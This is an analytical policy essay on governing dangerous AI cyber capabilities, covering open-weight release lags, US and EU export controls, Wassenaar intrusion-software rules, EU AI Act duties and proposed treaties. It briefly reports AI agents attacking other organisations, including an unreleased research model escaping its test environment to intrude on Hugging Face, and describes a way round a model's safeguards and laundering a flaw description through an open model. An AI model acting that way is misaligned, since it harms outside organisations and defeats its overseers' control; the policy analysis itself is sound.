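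AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June. On 70 separate tasks, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

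AISI cautions that these figures do not predict the next lag. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed, and it could not say when open models would match them. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, had apparently not matched them, because a lag of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from early in the year, before the jump.

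Government testers reached similar conclusions about other models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, then overtook GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that in joint British and American tests K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

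Even the weaker models are capable enough to be used in cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

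### What one country's restraint achieves

If state A forbids its companies to publish a dangerous model and state B does not, the ban may delay the spread of the dangerous capability by only four to seven months, or somewhat longer after a big jump in what models can do. Even perfect security for A's model weights would not lengthen the delay much, because developers in B catch up by training their own models.

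Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that diffusion erases a national lead too quickly for it to justify the permanent loss of safety rules. He cites older figures, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But rapid diffusion also limits what a safety rule can achieve when only one country has it.

The hospital's engineer could use a closed model during those few months to find and repair flaws, but this helps only if hospitals install the repairs promptly, and many do not. A treaty with a fixed list of dangerous models also could not keep up if its parties revised the list as slowly as states have revised the chemical weapons schedules.

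A ban on harmful uses therefore needs a companion rule on the release of weights, and that rule has to bind every state whose developers are close to the frontier. For now that means mainly the United States and China. (Export controls may still help at certain chokepoints, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues, but developers lose control once weights are public.)

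The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and in late 2026 several of them became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. These changes followed a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a speech that July, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

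DeepSeek went furthest in writing down its conditions. In December it published a policy that sorts models into three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company tests models intended for open release without the safeguards of its online service, because people who download them will not have those safeguards. DeepSeek may release a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model, but one that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

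A day later the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Whatever the reason, a company can withdraw its own rule overnight, but it cannot withdraw a law.

The policy's levels also rise each time another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, allowing DeepSeek to release more powerful models without the additional analysis. One careless developer could therefore loosen the rule for everyone who follows this approach. A treaty would need at least one fixed limit, even though dangerous abilities are hard to measure.

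The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Does an open release add much harm?

Supporters of open weights often reply that regulators should count only the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Criminals extorted money from hospitals long before they had language models, and they can already download other models. CrowdStrike's finding does not refute this, because hackers who used DeepSeek's model might have managed the same attacks without it. In biology, the trial of novices with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit from AI.

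This is a sound reason to leave weaker models alone, but it is less convincing for a model that lets many more people do what only experts could do before. Skilled attackers could already study a security fix to work out the flaw behind it, but there are few of them, and the Firefox experiment suggests that their skill is becoming easier to obtain. Counting only added harm also has the same weakness as DeepSeek's levels, because ten releases may each add a little harm to the one before and together add a great deal that no regulator assessed.

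### Openness as a defence

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and the supplier cannot change or withdraw it. During the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

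The Hugging Face example shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own experts, which most hospitals lack. Defenders can also get much of the benefit from a closed model if its developer gives them access, as Anthropic does with vetted organisations. However, they then depend on a company that may refuse access or later withdraw it, which is a real disadvantage, especially for defenders abroad.

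### Poorer states and displaced risk

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the broadest case against restriction. Most states cannot train a frontier model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and China and the United States have nearly as many regions with AI chips as the rest of the world combined. States that cannot train one can still download finished weights, adapt smaller models to their own languages and institutions, and keep their data at home. If rich states restrict access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unsupervised tools, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules. Regulators would see less of how people use AI, and the risk might not fall.

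Gomes's point about poorer states is strong, particularly if the governments that write the rule already have the best models. But it mostly concerns useful models in general. A hospital in a poor country can do a great deal with a model some months behind the frontier, so a rule limited to the few most dangerous releases would harm it less than the argument implies. The harm would be greatest in cybersecurity, because hospitals in poor countries also need the best tools for finding flaws. A treaty could offset this by guaranteeing them hosted access to those tools.

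The evidence that restriction displaces risk is indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans on things they want, but not how many would obtain a dangerous model whose developer had never published it. Such a model is harder to get than a smuggled chip or a public chatbot.

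Gomes also notes that customers can train away the safeguards of closed models if the provider lets them fine-tune. This is a fair criticism of providers that offer fine-tuning carelessly, but the provider still holds the altered model and can delete it, and can inspect the customer's training data. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run open models, but those controls face the same security and trust problems as chip-based verification.

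### Safeguards that last

Developers may be able to publish weights more safely if the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts on biology with possible weapons uses from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also largely resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

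Filtering is the most promising reply because it protects a model even after someone downloads it, but the protection is not permanent. On the assumptions used earlier for training costs, training on 300 million tokens would take a single leading chip about nine hours, so a government could easily train on far more if it had enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a request, so filtering hinders a novice without that information more than a weapons programme that already has it. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

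Filtering should work less well against cyberattacks. Specialist knowledge about viruses is a small and fairly separate part of biology, but a model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary programming. A filter thorough enough to stop the criminal would probably also spoil the model for the hospital's engineer. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

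## Export controls on model weights and on end uses

A developer can sell a copy of unpublished model weights to a foreign customer. Governments regulate such transfers through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. A licence may be required under a control list or an end-use catch-all. A control list names items by technical parameters, such as a rocket's payload and range, so it is a capability-based rule. An end-use catch-all covers unlisted items if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the government has told it of one. The catch-all targets use, but it applies before anyone has used the item, so in practice the exporter has to judge the buyer's purpose.

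### Closed weights on the American list

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the US export control list. The new entry, numbered 4E091, was part of a rule on the spread of AI that dealt mostly with chips. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) describes the entry as the first American export control on AI models.

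The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presumptively deny applications for destinations outside a short list of allied countries. When BIS issued the rule, it did not think any existing model met the threshold.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) sets out three exclusions:

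- weights that somebody has published
- a closed model built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever is higher
- any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one.

If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, an American company could then have exported a closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 without a licence. BIS had a sensible reason for this, since requiring a licence for one model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. But the exclusion made the American threshold depend on the least cautious publisher in the world, much as the limit in DeepSeek's release policy rises with each stronger open model. The allowance for extra training, 10^25 operations, was also generous. The example of fine-tuning given earlier took about 3 × 10^20 operations,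 so a company could have used more than 30,000 times as many to train a published model for attacks.

The rule also applied to foreign companies, since it covered weights trained anywhere on advanced chips subject to American export controls. Simpson Thacher gives the example of a Chinese company that had trained a model on such chips and would have needed a licence from Washington to transfer it to another Chinese company inside China. BIS had little means of detecting such a transfer, and the Chinese government would probably not have helped.

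### From weights to access

The entry had almost no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule, and its head told officials not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations, and Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* noted in July 2026 that the government could have revived it without any new procedure. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and did not replace it with a new entry for weights.

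By then the government had turned to access to models over the internet, which the entry did not cover. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of the leading closed models typically stay on servers in the United States, and only the use of their abilities crosses the border. BIS had long advised that this was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled know-how.

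On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, abandoned that position for two models. He wrote to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, and Anthropic has since said the government lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

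The letter cited a catch-all on foreign military intelligence, but it worked like a control list with two items because it applied to every foreigner in every country, regardless of intended use. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the problem sound minor, but if its account is right, the government cut off all foreign users over a request that a hospital's security engineer might routinely make.

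The legal basis was also doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that controlled "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not name such an item. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

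The rule of November 2026 extends control over access to chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of computing, on BIS's scale of processing performance, to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A leading Nvidia chip of 2023 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. On the assumptions used earlier for training costs, those chips would need ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore strict for anyone training a frontier model, but it is still 95 times the eight chips that could fine-tune the example model for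 attacks in a day.

BIS calls this an end-use control, although it mostly depends on who the customer is. A Chinese hospital group that rented 800 such chips to read X-rays would count towards the limit just as an arms maker would. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also says that "for" a Chinese company includes work for a customer from elsewhere who trains models for that company or supplies it with them. A cloud company may have to ask what its customers' customers are doing. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this, since the bill on remote access has not become law.

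### What the exporter knows

Because model weights have no list entry, a developer sending a copy of an ordinary frontier model abroad has to consider the older catch-all controls. In the United States, Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for certain missiles, or for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Other sections of Part 744 restrict exports to named companies and people.

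In these regulations, knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and officials may infer it if an exporter deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, called red flags, such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what the product is for, orders a product that doesn't suit its business, or turns down the usual installation and training. An exporter who notices a red flag has to ask questions before going ahead. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added one for cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train a model above the threshold, because the customer could easily send the finished weights abroad.

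The government can also require a licence regardless of what a company knows, by notifying it that a particular item, buyer or destination needs one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was one. A notice is quick and can draw on secret intelligence that exporters lack. It is also easy to abuse, because no one else has to see it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

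An exporter needs authorisation under Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 for an unlisted item if the authorities inform it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to notify to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. Article 5 sets out a similar procedure for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

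### A request for the weights

Suppose a software company in Myanmar asks an American developer for the weights of the flaw-finding model. Myanmar is under an EU arms embargo, and the American rule on military intelligence also applies to it. The company says it tests its clients' networks for security holes and needs to run the model on its own machines.

Under 4E091, the developer's lawyers would have needed to know only how much computation was used in training. If it was 10^26 operations or more, the developer would have needed a licence and would almost certainly not have got one. Now the lawyers have to investigate the buyer, a company with twelve employees. The buyer wants its own copy of the model even though hosted access would be cheaper, and it would like a version that refuses fewer requests. It mentions the army when the developer asks who its clients are.

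Whether the developer needs a licence depends on who the company's client is. The developer needs one if the client is the army's signals intelligence unit, because it then knows of a military-intelligence use. That rule does not apply if the client is the army's payroll office. The broader American rule on military users has covered only certain listed items for Myanmar, so the developer could probably send an unlisted set of weights. If the company will not answer, the developer cannot assume from its silence that no licence is needed, because deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.

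A European developer who received the same request would face a narrower rule. Article 4 defines a military end use mainly as building an item into listed military goods, or using equipment to develop, make or maintain them. An intelligence officer who runs the model on an ordinary server may be doing neither. The EU's military list includes software specially designed or modified for offensive cyber operations, so building the model into an attack program would fit the definition better. Article 5 would not apply if the army used the model to break into dissidents' phones, because it covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and the model was not.

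These rules require a company to work out what someone intends to do with a general-purpose model, which inspectors found very hard. The company can learn more than an inspector could because it can question the buyer before handing anything over, but it also wants the sale. The threat of prosecution is supposed to balance that interest, and it probably does for a large company with a compliance department.

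### After the file has gone

Suppose the buyer in Myanmar is honest, and for a year it uses the weights only to test banks' networks. Then the intelligence unit offers to buy a copy. American law still applies to the file, so the buyer would need a licence to pass it on. But the developer would not find out about the transfer, and BIS would have no way to see it.

Under the November rule, a data centre that starts to provide restricted computing with chips it already has must get a new licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Exporters must also obtain information about how data centres check their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. These requirements may work for chips because the chips stay in a building that an official can visit and need a steady supply of parts and new hardware,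 whereas the buyer of a set of model weights needs nothing more from the developer.

Neither technique covers weights that a developer has published. The American regulations exclude published software from the catch-all controls as well as from the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains the main shared list of dual-use goods, exempts software in the public domain from that list. The exemption protects scientific exchange and avoids prosecuting people for exporting files that are already widely available. But a developer that needs a licence to send dangerous weights to one doubtful customer can publish them to everyone without one. A rule could close this gap only by controlling the first publication, which is closer to a limit on release than to an export control.

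### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to agree on export controls for software that finds and exploits flaws. In December 2013, the 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, added controls aimed at companies that sold governments the means to spy on their critics. Researchers had found FinFisher, a British-German product, on the computers of Bahraini activists, and software from the Italian company Hacking Team had turned up on those of Moroccan journalists.

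The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, operate and deliver this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling that too might have required a victim to get a licence to carry an infected laptop across a border.

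The word "technology" caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw usually has to show that an attacker could exploit it, and an explanation of how to exploit it is arguably technology for developing intrusion software. If she lived in one country and the software's maker was in another, she might need a licence before reporting the flaw, and criminals could keep exploiting it while she waited. Companies had the same problem when their security staff worked in several countries.

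EU states began applying the controls at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the United States proposed stricter rules than the Wassenaar text required, including a presumption that it would refuse licences for tools that exploited unknown flaws. The proposal drew more than 200 comments, nearly all hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not be sure the participants could lawfully hand over what they found. The American government dropped its draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

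In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software to cover "command and control" of intrusion software rather than any communication with it. The United States applied the controls in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to them, and added an exception for most sales to friendly countries.

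The exemptions are a good fix, and whether they apply depends on the purpose of the disclosure. Someone may need a licence to send a description of a flaw to a spy agency, but doesn't need one to send the same description to the company that will fix it. Security researchers had asked for roughly this, and they have complained much less since.

It is less clear that the controls restrained the companies they were written for. A government can require an export licence and still grant it. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad licence and revoked it only in 2016, after an embarrassing leak of the company's emails. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control list, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the following years. The controls did give prosecutors a legal basis for charges. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former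 FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

Like the EU's rule on surveillance technology, the intrusion-software entry would not cover the flaw-finding model, though it might well cover a version fine-tuned to write attacks. The model's answers are a harder problem. If a hosted model gives a foreign customer a working attack with an explanation, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, even if access to the model is not an export. A researcher can ask a lawyer before sending one such explanation abroad, but a lawyer could hardly review each of the thousands that a model may write in a day.

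### National rules with international effects

Like the MTCR, Wassenaar is not legally binding. Its members decide by consensus what goes on the list, and each then decides for itself whether to grant licences. The EU has made the list binding law in its 27 member states. But Russia is a member and can block additions. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several governments have adopted their own controls on quantum computers and chip-making tools without waiting for consensus. China has never been a member, so Wassenaar could not bring the two leading AI powers under one rule even if its members agreed to list model weights.

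The United States adopted its control on model weights outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It claimed worldwide reach for the control because nearly everyone used American chips, and a foreign company had a reason to comply only as long as it needed more of them. China has its own export control law and has proposed a ban on exporting AI attack tools. If both governments tightened their rules at once, some dangerous models might spread more slowly, but the rules would not stop either government from using its own models against the other.

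States that own no frontier model see these controls differently. At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the letter to Anthropic, President Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its allies and its own AI companies. Other states had not consented to the order and had no forum for appealing it. A treaty could at least give them notice, published reasons and a guarantee that hospitals keep access to repair tools, and in return they would apply the same controls themselves.

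UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the one precedent for a duty on every state to control exports. It requires states to maintain effective export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russia and China voted for it, partly because it was aimed at terrorists and did not restrict their own arsenals. A similar resolution on model weights might win their votes for the same reason. However, Resolution 1540 does not prescribe a common control list, so a resolution copied from it would let each state decide which weights to treat as dangerous.

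## Combining capability triggers with limits on use

A rule can use a model's capability to decide which developers it covers, then require those developers to build certain safeguards or limit whom they serve. The 2026 text on autonomous weapons has a similar structure. For AI models, this combination could reduce the harm done by a rough threshold, because crossing it would lead to precautions rather than a ban. It could also let regulators check safeguards more closely if only a few developers need them. The EU AI Act already contains rules of this kind, separate from the prohibited practices in Article 5.

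### The EU's duties on the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must:

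- evaluate the model, including by searching for weaknesses and possible misuse as an attacker would
- assess the risks and reduce them
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A developer that publishes its model's weights has the same duties. Some open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk.

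The legal trigger is what the model can do. As Schwab and colleagues explain, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The threshold of 10^25 training operations only creates a presumption, which a provider may rebut by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks.

These duties do not specify who may use the model. The provider of the flaw-finding model might refuse to write attacks for anyone, or write them only for customers it has vetted, and either policy might be enough. The hospital's engineer can therefore keep her repair tool, but the regulator has to judge each provider's safeguards individually. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that supplies some of the missing detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft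 and Mistral have signed it. The code is one of only two documents in the survey by Schwab and colleagues that call for tests of how much a model adds to what its users could already do.

The reporting duty has gaps. A provider must report a serious incident "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline. The code covers near misses, but requires a provider to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. OpenAI's alert of June 2026 about its agents' message board would have been a near miss at most, and the staff who let the evaluation continue are unlikely to have concluded that it undermined the company's overall justification.

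### The first inquiries

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce risks. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company with inadequate safeguards faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The maximum percentage for a prohibited practice under Article 5 is more than twice as high.

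The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

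In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The investigation was at the stage of requests for information, which come before any formal proceedings, so it was not yet an accusation that either company had broken the law.

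Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the attacks. Some think it applies only to models already on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that they apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

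The official's reading would let the Commission investigate such incidents, but it weakens the duties that could prevent them. Assessing and reducing a risk is most useful before anything goes wrong, and on this reading the Act covers an unreleased model only after it has escaped. The gap probably comes from the requirement that a model be on the market rather than from the capability trigger, because OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to one it had already released. The market requirement suits most products, which seldom harm outsiders before they leave the factory. The EU could apply the duties from the start of training instead, but it would then be regulating laboratories in California over models that have not been offered to European customers.

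### States without a frontier developer

The EU has no frontier developer either, but American companies want access to its market of 27 countries. Most states have less to bargain with. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea impose a duty based on a property of the model itself. Korea's duty covers only models that reach a threshold of 10^26 training operations, are state of the art, and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore not be covered in Korea, but the EU would presume that it has systemic risk unless its provider rebutted the presumption.

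It is unclear how much the Korean law requires. The survey's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, yet its detailed findings list an article of Korea's 2025 AI act as a binding requirement for developers to do so. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that include such requirements, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

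Other states may benefit from the European rules without copying them, though researchers disagree about how much. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code change the model itself, so adapting them to each market would cost too much and developers will apply them everywhere. The benefit probably depends on the measure. Better security around a model's weights in California also protects a hospital in Nairobi, because a thief could use stolen weights to attack targets in either place. But filters are separate from the model, so a developer could turn them on only for European accounts.

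A state can also regulate the organisations that use models within its borders. Japan's government requires tests of the generative AI it buys, and repeats some of them after a major update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A state could add the EU's classification to such rules, for example by requiring hospitals to keep logs if they connect patient records to a model classified as having systemic risk. Such a rule would not stop a criminal abroad, but the state would not need its own testing laboratory.

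Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. Schwab and colleagues suggest that other states could send the Office their records of serious incidents, since it can demand answers from developers. This would be especially useful for failures that look minor in each country but recur in many, because no body in the survey is responsible for combining such reports. The Office may struggle to do this, however, because it reportedly lacks resources for its existing work.

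### Four proposed treaties

Most treaty proposals use computing power as a stand-in for capability, but they differ greatly in what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Miotti would ban the models that require the most computing power, while Scholefield and colleagues would test them first. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would stop countries from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit on training and asks when and how it should end.

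| Proposal | Trigger | What it requires or forbids | Changes and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 operations for regulation, 10^24 for a ban; also any human-level AI | Safeguards above the first threshold; above the second, no development, deployment, transfer, possession or use | Yearly review; withdrawal with six months' notice |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold set by national AI safety institutes | Tests during development, audits of security and management, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | The institutes revise the threshold |
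| If Anyone Builds It | Reports from 10^22 operations; a ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of a finished model | Approval and monitoring of reported training; large groups of AI chips only at monitored sites; limits on research | An agency can change thresholds; withdrawal with 12 months' notice |
| Finke | A limit on training compute, with no number fixed | No training above the limit | Five years, with a possible two-year extension; withdrawal with four months' notice |

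The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues comes closest to combining capability triggers with limits on use. The institutes would examine models above a compute threshold, and whether development continued would depend on the results. The treaty would ideally cover military models, which EU law largely leaves out. But it gives the institutes the two hardest decisions, where to set the threshold and which risks are unacceptable.

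Whether a treaty bans training or possession matters for models that already exist. If the flaw-finding model took 10^26 operations to train, the hospital would have to give it up under Miotti's treaty. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let the engineer keep using it, although its developer could not train it much further. Miotti's lower threshold would also affect the hospital, because it covers organisations that use a model as well as those that develop one. A hospital that used a modest model to book appointments might have to show that it followed the rules on safeguards.

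The If Anyone Builds It draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Formally, the rule tests purpose, but it infers that purpose from the amount of computing used.

Its limit on unmonitored chips is easier to check. A group of AI chips needs monitoring if it has more computing power than 16 leading Nvidia chips of 2023. Under the earlier training-cost assumptions, 16 such chips would need almost five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden group could not realistically break it. The same chips could break the 10^23 limit on further training in about six months. Adapting the earlier example model for attacks took 3 × 10^20 operations on eight chips, which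 is below even the lowest training threshold in the table.

The draft would deny AI chips to states that stay outside the treaty and allow parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy equipment that someone was using to build a superintelligence. Before withdrawing, a state would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. These terms are consistent with the drafters' belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, but governments that consider the danger much smaller are unlikely to accept them.

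Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies when it will have achieved its purpose and should end. He proposes that a new organisation use the five years to work out conditions for raising the limit. The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that a party could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

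Finke acknowledges that models would still improve under a fixed limit on computing. If better methods each year halved the computing needed for a given model, then after five years a limit of 10^24 operations would allow a model that takes 3.2 × 10^25 today, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Finke thinks that limits based directly on capability might not need conditions for ending them, because they would capture the danger more accurately. But nobody has yet specified levels of capability in a way that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

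### One model at two levels of access

AI companies already limit what customers can do with a model according to who they are. Anthropic's public Fable 5.1 blocks some work that vetted organisations can do with Mythos 5.1, and the public version of OpenAI's Astra does not write demonstration attacks. Companies set such limits because of a model's dangerous abilities, but the limits apply to access and use.

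According to cash.ch, Virkkunen thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She is right if the safeguards do not work, but if they do, withholding the model deprives hospitals of a tool for repairing their software and does not stop another developer from releasing a similar one.

The engineer can use the public version to find and repair a flaw. If she needs a demonstration attack to prove the flaw is real, she must apply for the restricted version, and a small foreign hospital might not qualify. The criminal can also find a flaw with the public version by claiming the software is his. The model will not write the attack, but he can take its description of the flaw to an open-weight model with no effective safeguards. The developer's logs would then contain only a request that looks like hers. Whether the military unit gets access probably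 depends on its country.

A company that vets its customers applies a purpose test, much as an exporter does when it questions a buyer. But if the company hosts the model, it can keep monitoring the customer and withdraw access.

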